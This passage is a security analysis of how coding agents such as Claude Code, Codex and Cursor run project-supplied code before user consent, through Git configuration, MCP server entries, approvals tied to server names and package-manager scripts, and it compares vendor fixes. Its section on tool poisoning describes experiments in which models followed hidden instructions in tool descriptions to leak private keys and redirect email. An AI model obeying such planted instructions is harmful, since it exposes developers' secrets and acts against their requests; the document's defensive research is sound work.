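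It was apparently also the fix for the early requests. Anthropic's advisory doesn't specify the method, and MITRE's record mentions only that version 2.0.65 contains a patch. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that the agent now holds back all network operations until the user consents. This is consistent with Anthropic's current documentation, under which most of a project's environment variables take effect only after the user trusts the project. Anthropic also lists many variables that a project can never set, but the one for the request address isn't among them. A team may have a good reason to share that address, since some companies send all their requests through their own gateway.

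Delaying an action until after the trust prompt gives no protection if the user mistakenly answers yes. It also gives none in headless mode, where Claude Code never shows the prompt and applies the project's variables at start-up.

Anthropic's advisory for CVE-2026-33068 doesn't say how the flaw was fixed either. Version 2.1.53, which fixed the skipped prompt, probably changed the order so that Claude Code settled the question of trust before it used the project's choice of permission mode. Refusing the project's setting would have been another obvious repair, because a stranger's project should not be able to turn off the user's permission checks, and refusal works whatever the user answers. But the documentation suggests that refusal came later. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.257, bypassPermissions took effect from any settings file, so a project could still select that mode for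 about 200 version numbers after the fix.

The later refusal was the better fix. A user who trusts a project enough to work on it has not necessarily agreed to let the agent run everything without asking, and the trust prompt is a poor place to decide both. Developers lose little, because they can still select the mode in their own settings or for a single session.

Refusal is harder to apply to environment variables, because there are many of them and most are harmless. Anthropic has extended its list of forbidden variables several times. Until version 2.1.251, a project could set some variables that determined where Claude Code wrote its own files, and until 2.1.282 it could set the destination for usage data. Microsoft introduced Workspace Trust after a similar pattern of fixing problems one at a time. A list of permitted variables would be safer than a list of forbidden ones, at least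 before consent, because a variable that nobody had considered would have to wait. Claude Code partly works this way already. Variables that Anthropic has classified as safe, such as those for timeouts, take effect at start-up from any file, while most others from a project wait for trust.

A project's permission rules apply immediately if they block an action or make the agent ask first, but rules that allow an action without asking wait until the user trusts the folder. A hostile project can use the restrictive rules to make the agent less useful, but not to gain access, so there is no need to delay them. Anthropic also doesn't have to judge each rule separately, because the agent can tell from the rule's type whether it restricts or permits.

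## Seven coding agents and Git: a status check that can run the repository's program

Anthropic decides what a project may put in Claude Code's settings file, so it can refuse or delay a dangerous setting. It has no such control over Git, which reads its own configuration file from inside the repository. Some settings in that file specify a program that Git runs during ordinary work. On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published GitSpawn, a set of eight findings in seven coding agents that ran Git without guarding against this.

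### Why asking what has changed can start a program

When an agent starts, it usually checks Git for the current branch and the files changed since the last commit. According to paddo, this information goes into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives at the start of a session. If the developer then types "finish this", the model can probably infer the task from three half-edited files and a branch named after a login bug.

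Finding the branch is easy because Git keeps its name in a small text file. To find the changed files, Git has to compare the files on disk with its index, a list of the tracked files and their state when Git last checked. This can be slow in a very large repository, so Git has a performance setting that contains a command for identifying changed files more quickly. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that Git runs this command whenever it refreshes the index, and that agents' background status checks refresh it.

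Git accepts this setting from the repository's own configuration, so whoever prepared the folder can choose the command, even one unrelated to finding changed files. An agent that only checks the repository's status can therefore run a stranger's program with the developer's access to files and keys.

Other settings name programs for editing messages, scrolling through long output, supplying passwords or showing differences between files. Another sets where Git looks for its hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain points. These are separate from the hooks in an agent's settings.

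Because the agent's own code starts Git, approval prompts and the sandbox usually don't apply. Francisco Rosales of Manifold, quoted by paddo, wrote, "The permission model never sees it." Even if the agent asked for approval, it would be asking to run a status check, which almost any developer would allow.

### A zip archive can carry the configuration, but a clone does not

When a developer clones a repository, Git writes a new configuration file on the developer's machine instead of copying the source's. Cloning a hostile repository or fetching later changes from it is therefore not enough for the attacks in GitSpawn. The folder has to arrive with Git's hidden directory already inside, which can happen with a zip archive, a shared drive, a USB stick or a service that synchronises folders. paddo notes that every demonstration in Manifold's post used a zip. Many archives don't carry this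 risk because they contain only the source files, without the hidden directory.

The limit matters because most developers get strangers' code by cloning it, but it is less reassuring to someone who has received a client's archive or a colleague's folder. Git also doesn't track its own configuration file, so the file never appears in a pull request or among the code on GitHub. A stranger could send a developer a copy of a popular project the developer trusts, with every tracked file identical to the original but the configuration changed.

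### Earlier repairs in editors and in Git

VS Code had this flaw in 2021. The editor already had Workspace Trust, but its Git integration did not wait for the user's answer to the trust prompt. Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2021-43891) in version 1.63.1 by blocking Git operations until the user trusted the folder. JetBrains, another maker of code editors, fixed a similar flaw soon afterward. Nizry identifies it as CVE-2022-24346 and says it affected versions before 2021.3.1, but paddo gives the number as CVE-2022-24345.

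Security researcher Justin Steven published a fuller account in March 2022. Besides VS Code and the JetBrains editors, he listed Atom, Visual Studio and command-line prompts that display a branch name. Those prompts ran Git as soon as a developer entered the folder in a terminal, even without opening an editor.

grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, a post from a company that sells a security tool for agents, quotes Steven's record of the Git project's position. Git's maintainers regarded these settings as features and had no plans to change how Git treats them. This is easier to understand given that a clone doesn't copy the file. In the normal case, the person running Git wrote the configuration, and there is nothing wrong with a program obeying its user's settings.

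Steven also described a way around the limit on clones. A bare repository contains only the data that Git normally keeps in its hidden directory. If someone stores one among the ordinary files of another repository, a clone copies it, including its configuration, and Git may apply that configuration when a tool runs Git inside that folder. In October 2022, Git 2.38 added a setting that stops Git from using such nested repositories, but it is off by default.

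Commentators often recommend this setting, but it doesn't address the route that Manifold used. On 9 September 2026, grith tested a folder that arrived with hostile configuration in the usual place, using a program that only left a marker file. The program ran under Git's default settings, and it ran again with the 2022 protection turned on, because the folder contained no buried repository. It did not run when grith blanked the dangerous setting for that one call to Git. The protection worked against a buried repository, which is what Git's developers designed it for.

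### One command held back and five still running

The log that led Nizry to the key helper flaw in Claude Code also included Git's status check, the same action that had let projects run programs in VS Code.

In version 2.0.34, released on 5 November 2025, Anthropic stopped running that check before the user answered. Nizry then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands without approval. These retrieved the remote repository's address and the user's email address, checked whether the folder was inside a repository, and listed the files changed in the last thousand commits and the existing worktrees.

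None of the five was obviously dangerous, and Nizry's first attempts to exploit them failed. A setting that names a program for scrolling through output had no effect, because Claude Code captured Git's output instead of displaying it in an interactive terminal. Another attempt relied on Git using an external program to compare files, but the agent had asked only for file names, so Git didn't compare the contents. Nizry finally succeeded with signature checking. The repository's configuration could make Git verify commit signatures while it listed the history, and could also choose the program that verified them.

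The failed attempts were blocked by chance, because of how the agent called Git. If a developer at Anthropic had asked for slightly more detail in the history, one of those obstacles might have disappeared. Anthropic could not have been expected to foresee the signature route either, since Nizry had to search Git's documentation to find it. Version 2.0.71 closed that route. Nizry says Anthropic's patches moved the risky actions to after the trust prompt.

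### GitSpawn and the vendors' responses

Manifold reported its eight findings between 26 June and 20 July 2026. When it retested the unfixed ones on the day it published, four were still open.

| Agent | What the vendor did with the report | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Published three CVE records | Fixed, in version 0.131.0 of the command-line agent |
| Claude Code, first finding | Closed it as a duplicate of a report from the same day | Fixed by version 2.1.196 |
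| Claude Code, second finding | Closed it as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open in version 2.1.252 |
| Cursor | Closed it as a duplicate | Fixed |
| goose | Acknowledged it and published an advisory | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |
| Hermes Agent | Did not respond | Open in version 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Accepted it | Open in version 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Closed it as a duplicate of a report it had already dismissed as informative | Open in version 1.0.13 |

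The programs ran at different points. According to The Hacker News, they ran in Claude Code and Hermes Agent before the user had accepted the trust prompt, and in another agent before the user had logged in. The goose flaw required the user to start a code review. OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026) reproduces goose's explanation that the review command ran Git to collect the changes without removing settings an attacker might control. Git ran before goose contacted the model, so the attack needed no prompt injection and no model could have refused it.

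OpenAI's three records each concern a different Git setting. The first, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), concerns the helper that finds changed files, and it affects both the command-line agent and the desktop app. OpenAI states in this record that the helper ran outside Codex's command sandbox and without an approval prompt. The other two affect only the desktop app. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) concerns Git's hooks, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) concerns filters, which are programs that convert a file's contents before Git stores or compares them.

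The filter flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, while the other two score 7.3 each. The difference looks misleading because the higher score is based on a network attack that requires no action by the user. According to OpenAI's own description, the user must open a prepared folder, as in the other two cases.

Several groups were finding these flaws at about the same time. Five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, and OpenAI credited its three CVEs to three unrelated research groups. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) records that a flaw in how Codex handled configuration files also came up at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. Attackers could probably find the weakness too, since so many researchers found it independently. None of the three Codex flaws was on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities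 when OpenCVE published its records.

Users were unlikely to learn about some of the fixes. paddo found no advisory from Cursor, and no mention of Git or the trust prompt in Claude Code's changelog for 2.0.34, 2.1.196 or any later version. OpenAI's records were public, but not among the security advisories in Codex's own repository.

Hermes Agent got a fix on 2 September, the day after Manifold published. Manifold says six attempts to reach the project through five channels had produced no response before then. VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* confirms that versions up to 0.21.0 are vulnerable and says the program ran once the user opened the folder and sent any message. HOL's *CVE-2026-71963*, a write-up of the repair, says the program ran before the first message. When HOL wrote, the fix was in the source code but not yet in a numbered release, so someone who installed the newest release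 would still have had the flaw.

The second Claude Code finding is harder to assess. grith searched the program files of versions 2.1.263, 2.1.265 and 2.1.266 and found text that overrides three Git settings, including the one behind most of these reports. It concluded that Claude Code now applies these overrides every time it calls Git. But finding that text doesn't prove that every call uses it, and Manifold has not said which setting the second finding involves. Manifold's own test on 1 September is still the most recent direct test of this finding, and of Qwen Code and Grok Build.

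### Holding Git back or overriding its settings

An agent can wait to run any Git command until the user trusts the folder, as VS Code has done since 2021, or it can run Git immediately but override the dangerous settings on each call.

paddo favours holding Git back, and sees Claude Code as a warning about the alternative. In paddo's reading, Anthropic's later fix removes particular settings at each place where the agent calls Git, so every new feature that uses Git has to remember to do the same. This is an inference from Manifold's wording, but the second finding supports it, because that route was still open two months after Anthropic had closed the first.

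Claude Code's earlier history shows similar problems with holding commands back. Version 2.0.34 held back one command but not five others. Anthropic then moved the rest, but Manifold found the original start-up behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026, more than seven months after the first repair. Anthropic has not explained how it returned. Neither method had failed in principle, but Anthropic seems to have applied each one to individual calls, so a later change to the agent could undo the protection without anyone noticing.

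Before consent, not running Git at all is still the better rule, because nobody has to know which settings are dangerous. The Hermes repair had to cover ten places where the agent ran Git automatically, and several kinds of setting at each. Two of those settings can start a program when Git displays differences between files. Each needed its own switch, because tests showed that turning off either one left the other working.

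Delaying the status check until after the trust prompt also loses little, because the model doesn't need the list of changed files until the user gives it some work, which normally happens after the prompt. If the designers want to show the branch name earlier, the agent can read it from Git's text file without starting Git.

Restricting what a program does in an untrusted folder only works if the restrictions also cover the program's own routine calls. Zed opens every new project in restricted mode, but Vulners' *CVE-2026-44465* reports that before version 0.227.1, a folder's Git configuration could still run a program in that mode, as had happened in VS Code.

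Holding back until the user says yes gives no protection afterwards, and there are good reasons to keep overriding the settings. A user may trust a project's authors without trusting whoever packed the archive. Even a developer who has read all the code and reasonably decided to trust it won't have seen the configuration unless they looked in a hidden directory.

In headless mode, there may be no trust prompt to wait for. When there isn't one, overriding is the only one of the two methods that lets the agent use Git safely. paddo tested Claude Code 2.1.259 in headless mode, in a folder nobody had trusted, with a harmless program that would write the time to a file if Git ran it. The file stayed empty. Running Git by hand in the same folder did start the program, so the test setup worked. paddo did not test the second route, which would have meant paying for a run without knowing which setting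 to try.

An override normally replaces the user's configuration as well as the repository's, so a developer who chose a helper to speed up Git in a huge repository loses that benefit when the agent calls Git. Turning off filters can be worse, because some projects use them to store large files outside Git, and without the filter Git may report changes that nobody made. An agent could avoid this by ignoring only the repository's values and keeping the user's, much as VS Code does with extension settings in restricted mode.

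An agent could combine the two methods by sending every Git command through a single function that refuses to run before consent and overrides the risky settings afterward. A new feature would then get both protections without its author having to think about them. Running a version of paddo's test automatically before each release would probably have caught the flaw when it returned in June.

grith proposes a further layer, which is to have the operating system watch everything the agent starts, including programs started by Git. In its own demonstration, a program launched through Git tried to read a decoy private key. grith's tool paused the read until a person approved it, and blocked the program from deleting the evidence afterward. This is one test by a company of its own product, but the approach does cover the gap that OpenAI described in Codex, where the sandbox did not apply to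 the agent's own calls. It limits the damage from a hostile program without preventing the program from starting, so an agent that relied on it alone would still fail the working test.

### When the project supplies Git itself

Overriding settings works only if the agent is running the real Git. On Windows, Cursor would also run a fake Git file from the open project, the flaw it fixed in August 2026. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, published on 14 July 2026, the firm found the flaw on 15 December 2025.

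Cursor searched for Git in several places, including the project. Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator. The calculator opened when the project did, and because Cursor kept calling Git, more calculators appeared for as long as the project stayed open. *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 8.7.

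An ordinary clone is enough for this attack because the false Git is a file in the repository. Cursor argued that the practical risk was limited because the flaw affected only Windows and required a file with a specific name in the project's top folder. But an attacker who publishes a repository chooses the name and location of every file in it. The attack then only requires someone to open the project in Cursor on Windows, which is not unusual.

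Garraghan of Mindgard told The Hacker News (2026) that VS Code does not have this flaw and that Cursor introduced it after building its own version of the editor. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* adds that Git for Windows itself avoids searching the current folder to prevent this problem. HackerOne, which handles Cursor's bug reports, first closed Mindgard's report as informative and out of scope. It reproduced the flaw and reopened the report the same day, and Mindgard then spent months asking for updates.

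Overriding Git's settings would not have helped here, because a fake Git can ignore the overrides. Delaying Git until the user trusted the project would have protected people who had not yet done so, but Cursor leaves Workspace Trust off by default, so most of its users were never asked. Cursor confirmed in a forum thread, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, that the August fix is separate from Workspace Trust. It therefore protects users whether or not they have turned the trust check on, and it still works after they have trusted the folder.

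## Codex and Cursor: starting the tool servers a project lists

A project's list of MCP servers includes the command that starts each one, so the project can supply the program that the agent runs, whereas a hostile Git configuration interferes with a program that the agent would have started in any folder. In 2025, researchers at Check Point found a way to make Codex run one of these server commands without asking for approval. They also found that Cursor asked for approval once and then ran the command even if it had since been changed.

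### From a line of configuration to a running server

The entry for a local server has a name, a command and usually some arguments. To connect, the agent runs the command, which starts a process on the developer's machine, then exchanges messages with it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the program that starts them. For a remote server, the agent sends requests over the network without starting a process.

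Once connected, the agent requests a list of the server's tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and can contain further descriptions. The agent passes all of this to the model so that the model can choose which tools to use. If the model later chooses one, the agent sends the call to the server, often after asking the user for approval.

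| Stage | What the agent does | What a hostile server entry can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the entry | Nothing yet |
| 2 | Runs the command, or contacts a remote server | Run any program as the developer, or learn that someone has opened the project |
| 3 | Gets the list of tools and gives it to the model | Steer the model |
| 4 | Sends a call that the model has chosen | Receive whatever the model put in the call |

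The familiar approval prompt appears at stage 4, too late to stop a local command from running. The command doesn't have to start a real server, because the agent has to run it before finding out that no server is responding.

Under the working test, stage 2 must wait for consent if the entry came from the project. A server from the developer's own settings can start before consent, because it would start in any folder.

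### Codex: a project that replaced the user's settings

Codex keeps a developer's settings in a folder in the home directory, but an environment variable can set a different location. Many projects contain an environment file, which lists variables for the project's own software. Codex read this file at launch and applied the variables to itself.

Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI*, describe combining these two features. Their environment file moved Codex's settings folder into the project, where they had placed a configuration that listed an MCP server. When a developer started Codex in that repository, it treated the project's configuration as the developer's own and immediately ran the server's command, without prompting the developer or checking the command. The researchers had the command create a file, then open the calculator, then give them remote control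 of the machine.

Letting only the user's settings start servers would not have prevented this, because the project had changed which settings Codex treated as the user's. Claude Code's worktree flaw had a similar cause. An agent has to determine where the user's settings and records are before it reads anything from the project, and the project must not be able to change where the agent looks for them.

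Check Point reported the flaw to OpenAI on 7 August 2025. OpenAI fixed it on 20 August in version 0.23.0, which stops environment files from silently moving the settings folder into a project. Mill and Vanunu tested the new version and found that their attack no longer worked.

Codex 0.23.0 fixed the flaw, although the official catalogue entry suggests otherwise. GCVE's copy of that entry, *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), describes the flaw as affecting version 0.23.0 "and before", which would make 0.23.0 the last vulnerable version. This wording is probably a slip. The entry's field for affected versions contains no number, and its only reference is Check Point's article, which names 0.23.0 as the fix. Check Point found the flaw and tested the fix. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in OpenAI Coding Agent Could Facilitate Attacks on Developers* also gives 0.23.0 as the patched release, but relies on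 Check Point. Version 0.23.0 is still unsafe to use, because Codex's Git flaws lasted well beyond that release.

The August fix dealt with the redirection, but a project can also list servers openly in its own Codex configuration file. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex loads a project's configuration only when the user trusts the project. The *Configuration Reference* gives the same rule, and *Advanced Configuration* applies it to hooks, so a project's hooks require this trust while the user's own hooks do not. This was the documented behaviour in April and May 2026.

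Codex's rule is simpler than Claude Code's because it holds back all of a project's settings, including any that OpenAI adds later, until the developer decides whether to trust the project. This delays harmless preferences too, but a developer loses little in the few seconds before answering. The rule covers only what Codex itself loads as configuration, so it could not stop the GitSpawn attacks.

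### Cursor: an approval that outlived its command

Cursor asked for approval before it started a project's MCP server for the first time. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that Cursor tied this approval only to the name of the server's entry in the project's configuration file, so anyone who could edit the file could change the command and keep the approval. Check Point called the flaw MCPoison.

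An attacker would add a server entry with a harmless command to a shared repository and wait for a colleague to approve it. The attacker would then replace the command but keep the server's name. When the colleague next updated their copy of the repository or reopened Cursor, the new command ran without a prompt. It ran again each time they opened the project, so the attacker could regain access even after the first program had stopped.

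This attack is harder to carry out than the one on Codex because it requires write access to a repository the victim already uses and an earlier approval from the victim. But a developer who read the original command carefully and correctly judged it safe was as exposed as one who approved it without looking.

Check Point reported MCPoison on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not specifically mention the flaw. In Check Point's tests of that version, any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, brought up the prompt again.

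### When consent runs out

The developer had approved a particular command. Once it changed, the entry was unapproved again, because the developer had not agreed to the new command Cursor was about to run. Pulling a colleague's changes or switching to another branch can cause this. An agent that checks for consent only when someone first opens a folder will miss both cases.

Trust in a folder can reasonably last longer than approval of a command. In VS Code, trusting a folder is a judgement about the project's authors, which can still hold after their code changes. Approving a command is narrower because the user has judged the command itself.

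An agent can enforce the narrower kind by storing a fingerprint of the approved entry, a short value computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. Before each start, the agent computes the fingerprint again and, if it has changed, asks the user to approve the entry again. direnv, a tool that loads settings when someone enters a folder, also ties approval to a file's content. The approval must also be stored where the project can't supply or change it, as Claude Code's early server flaw shows, because in that case the project's own settings could supply the approval.

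Cursor asks again even if only a space has changed, so it doesn't have to judge which differences matter. It could ignore formatting and compare only the command and its arguments, but a space inside an argument can change what a program does, and a mistake about which differences matter would let an attacker back in. Teams probably edit their server lists far less often than their code, so the strict rule should cause few extra prompts.

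A change to the program is harder to detect when the entry stays the same. Some commands run a script stored in the project, and others download the latest release of a package each time they start. A fingerprint of the entry covers neither the script nor the package. The agent could include the script in the fingerprint and insist on a fixed package version, but other files that the script loads, or other packages that the package depends on, could still change. The operator of a remote server can replace everything behind the address without altering any file on the developer's machine.

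There is no obvious rule for which changes should require new approval, short of asking about every change in the repository. A workable compromise is to ask again when the command or a project file it directly runs changes, and to use a sandbox to limit the damage from less direct changes. This still leaves gaps, but it would catch a direct replacement like the one in MCPoison without making the developer approve every commit.

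### Instructions in a tool's description

Even a server that starts with the user's approval can influence the model before the user approves any tool call. *MCP Security Notification* (Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, Invariant Labs, 1 April 2025) appears to be the earliest published account of this attack, which it calls tool poisoning. A malicious server puts instructions for the model in the description of a harmless-looking tool. The model reads the whole description, while the user typically sees a shortened version.

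In the first of two experiments, the researchers gave Cursor a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description instructed the model to read the user's MCP settings and a private login key and to include them in an extra input. The model did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation prompt did not show the key, even when expanded.

The second experiment used a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one that offered another tool for adding numbers. That tool's description contained false instructions about email. When the user asked the agent to send a message to a particular person, the agent sent it to the attacker instead. The malicious tool didn't have to run. A user who approved calls one at a time would have seen only a request to run the trusted email tool, with the attacker's address among its inputs.

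*Jumping the line*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits on 21 April 2025, focused on timing. It used the term "line jumping" because the server's text reaches the model before the checks meant to control the server. In its example, a false claim about the user's operating system made the model add a harmful command to every command it proposed. The user could see the addition and refuse it, but people often use an assistant for work they don't know well, and may not recognise that part of an unfamiliar command is out of place.

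Invariant Labs also described a "rug pull", in which a server changes its descriptions after the user has approved it. This resembles MCPoison, except that the attacker controls the server and doesn't need to edit the project.

Some software makers don't regard any of this as a flaw in their products. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes five reports sent to four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft answered that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. This is a good argument for local servers, because a malicious program running with the developer's privileges can read a private key directly, without tricking a model into fetching it. The argument is much weaker for a remote or sandboxed server, which may be able to reach the developer's files only by getting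 the model to send them.

### How often models obey

*MCPTox* (2025), an early benchmark, tested poisoned tool descriptions separately from the more familiar attacks in a tool's output. Text from those attacks was much less effective when moved into a description, so results for ordinary prompt injection are a poor guide to how well poisoned descriptions work. Shaikh and Montaruli report that the benchmark's highest success rate was 72.8%, but that it counted any requested call the model produced as a success, whether or not anything ran.

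Their own study ran the tools, combining 18 models, 45 attacks and 12 ways of connecting a model to tools. Eleven of these were frameworks (code libraries for building agents), and the twelfth was OpenAI's programming interface with no framework. In each test the agent received a harmless request and had access to a legitimate server, a malicious server and a folder with a planted secret. A separate server recorded anything sent to the attacker's address.

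The attack succeeded in 2,113 (22.9%) of the 9,215 tests that gave a result. Just over half of the attacks placed their instructions in a tool's description, and these succeeded 27.2% of the time. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent sent out a tool call that served the attacker. They confirmed that the secret itself had arrived in only 255 tests, partly because many of the calls went to dummy tools on the malicious server, which recorded the call without sending anything on.

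The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 0.4% of tests, against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 12.4% and against Amazon's Nova Pro in 49.7%. Nine of the twelve set-ups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the twelve checked what the descriptions contained. One framework, Pydantic AI, had a lower rate of 16.6% because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the attacks.

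A rate of 0.4% is encouraging, but the attacks came from published research, and Shaikh and Montaruli caution that some models may have been trained on similar ones. Claude Sonnet 5 carried out the injected instruction only ten times, but in four of those it had first identified the prompt injection. The study did not test Codex or Cursor, whose prompts and sandboxes might stop some of these calls.

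The researchers also tried scanning descriptions for suspicious wording. Their scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 ordinary descriptions, six of them because they legitimately mentioned another tool by name. It missed instructions written in other languages or phrased as company policy. Scanning can remove the crudest attacks, but an agent that relied on it before consent would let through more than half of the 45.

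### What the protocol says about consent

The tools chapter of the protocol's current specification, dated 28 July 2026, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications make clear which tools the model can see (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The general principles are stricter. In both Model Context Protocol's November 2025 version and a draft of the current one, applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". They must also get consent before exposing the user's data to a server, and should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

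The consent principles are not formal requirements, because the specification gives "must" its formal meaning only in capital letters and the principles use lower case. The specification also acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce them. Even an application that followed them fully could start a server and give its tool descriptions to the model without asking the user, because the rule on tools applies only when the agent is about to call one.

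The protocol's security guidance formally requires an application to show the full command, warn that it will run code, and wait for the user's explicit approval before starting a local server. The requirement grew out of Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposal that criticised the specification for having no such rules. But it covers "one-click" installation, in which someone adds a server through a link or button, and a server entry that arrives with a cloned repository involves no click. The case for asking is stronger with a cloned repository, since the developer may not know that the project lists a server.

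Changes after approval get less attention. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lets an agent ask a server to notify it when the list of tools changes, and each list comes with a hint about how long the agent may reuse it. A malicious server can change its tools without sending a notice. The maintainers of the protocol's software kit made the same point when they rejected one of Shaikh and Montaruli's reports, and said that applications should review tool calls instead. That advice is reasonable but limited, because in the email experiment the call came from a trusted tool and only the address was wrong.

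The agent can check for changes itself. *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a program that Trail of Bits released in July 2025, which sits between an agent and its servers. It records each server's tool descriptions and general instructions at first use so that it can detect later changes. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined makes this comparison. The current specification should make the comparison easier, because a server's tool list no longer varies from one connection to the next and servers should return the tools in a consistent order, which the protocol's designers introduced to help with caching.

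Recording a tool's first description lets an agent apply Cursor's rule for commands to tools as well, by keeping a new or altered description from the model until the user accepts it. The first description may still be unsafe. Few people will read a long description closely, so after an update the agent should show only the words that changed.

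## Package managers: dependency checks and installs that run code

Before an agent can run most projects, it has to install the packages they depend on, using a package manager such as npm, pnpm, Bun or Yarn for JavaScript. Like Git, a package manager reads settings from the project it runs in. It may also run other people's code as a normal part of installing a package.

### Four steps behind one command

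A JavaScript project lists its dependencies in a manifest, often with a range of acceptable versions for each. A lock file records the exact versions the package manager chose last time. The project controls both files.

An agent first has to detect which package manager the project uses. A single install command then makes the manager work out which version of each package to install, download the packages and run their install scripts.

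| Step | What project-controlled files can influence |
|---|---|
| Detecting the package manager | Which manager the agent picks, and which program answers if the agent asks the manager about itself |
| Working out versions | Which packages the manager chooses and which server it asks |
| Downloading packages | Which addresses the manager contacts and, in one npm case, which program did the fetching |
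| Running install scripts | Which commands run, and which of them count as approved |

An agent can tell which package manager a project uses without running it. According to Knip's *Yarn*, Knip, a tool that looks for unused code, turns on its Yarn support when it finds a Yarn lock file in the project's top folder. A misleading lock file would at worst make such a tool pick the wrong manager.

To work out versions, the manager usually contacts a registry, the server that lists the available packages. According to Yarn's documentation, a project's settings can set the registry, so a hostile project could make the developer's machine contact an attacker's server. That would fail the working test even if no code runs. In other languages, this step can also run code. *Install script allowlists* (2026), a survey of package managers, notes that build files for the Java build tool Gradle are programs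 that run before any of the project's code is compiled.

Downloading a package can itself run code. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (February 2026) warned that a package npm fetches directly from a Git repository could include a settings file that changed which program npm ran as Git. That program ran during the download, so telling npm to ignore install scripts did not prevent it.

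Running a project's tests can also trigger an installation. By default, pnpm 11 checks the project's dependencies before running one of its scripts and installs them if necessary.

### Asking Yarn for its version

Until version 1.0.39, Claude Code checked Yarn's version number at start-up, before the user had answered the trust prompt. This check could cause Yarn to load code from the project. Anthropic's advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-65099, which GitLab reproduces, describes two ways this could happen.

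A project's Yarn settings can list plugins, which are add-on programs that Yarn loads when it starts. The settings can also give the location of another copy of Yarn, which then runs instead of the user's own for any command in the folder, even a request for the version number. Teams use this to keep one release of Yarn in the repository so that everyone builds with the same version, but in a stranger's repository the file could be any program.

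As with Git's status check, the problem was that the project could make Yarn run other code once the agent had started it.

Anthropic published two records for this check. The first, CVE-2025-59828, is dated 24 September 2025 and reproduced in GCVE (2025). It covers plugins in Yarn 2.0 and later and lists the older Yarn Classic as unaffected. CVE-2025-65099 followed on 19 November, and the catalogue record behind GitLab's entry limits it to Yarn 3.0 and later. Both records give 1.0.39 as the fixed version. Claude Code had reached version 1.0.87 by 26 August, so the fix was out at least four weeks before the first record. Neither record specifies whether Claude Code now runs the check later or no longer runs it. The US government assessed both flaws within a day of publication and recorded no exploitation.

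An agent can safely check which version of Yarn the user has installed and which version the project expects. It can find the installed version by running Yarn in an empty folder outside the project, where the project's settings don't apply. It can often read the expected version from the project's manifest. The University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* shows a manifest field that specifies the exact version of Yarn to use. If that field is missing, the agent can leave the expected version unknown until the user trusts the project.

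pnpm has since made a similar change to how it updates itself. The release notes for version 11.18, reproduced in BTClock's *chore(deps): update pnpm to v11.18.0*, say that its self-update command no longer takes any instruction from the project. A project's settings can no longer redirect the download or attach credentials to it, and pnpm no longer loads the project's default file of custom code during the update.

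### Why install scripts became optional

Install scripts have ordinary uses, such as compiling part of a package for the user's computer or downloading a browser for a testing tool. For years, npm ran them automatically for every dependency, including indirect ones the developer had never heard of.

A common defence of running install scripts by default was that developers would run the package's code anyway. npm's *Make install scripts opt-in*, the accepted proposal for changing the default, argues that an install script runs even if the program never uses the package. If a developer mistypes a package's name, a malicious script can run before they notice. It can also attack a build machine that compiles the application but never runs it. The proposal cites the Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025, which spread to more than 500 packages by using install scripts to steal maintainers' credentials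 and publish infected versions of their other packages.

The four JavaScript managers now block most dependency scripts by default, but they made the change at different times and handle unapproved scripts differently.

| Manager | When the default blocked dependency scripts | How a project allows a script | What happens to an unapproved script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Since it gained an install command, apart from a built-in list of trusted packages | A list of trusted packages in the manifest | Bun doesn't run it |
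| pnpm | Version 10, January 2025 | A list in the project's configuration | Version 11 fails the install by default |
| Yarn | Version 4.14, April 2026 | A setting for each package | Yarn doesn't run it |
| npm | Version 12, July 2026 | A list in the manifest, tied to a package version by default | npm skips it and prints a warning |

pnpm's change followed an attack on Rspack, a JavaScript build tool, in which an install script ran software that mined cryptocurrency. Gooding (2025), in *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default*, quotes pnpm's lead maintainer, Zoltan Kochan, as saying that every such incident brought "a tsunami of requests" for stricter rules. Most people who answered his poll supported blocking. Kochan also gave a competitive reason, which was that Bun already blocked the scripts and could claim to be more secure.

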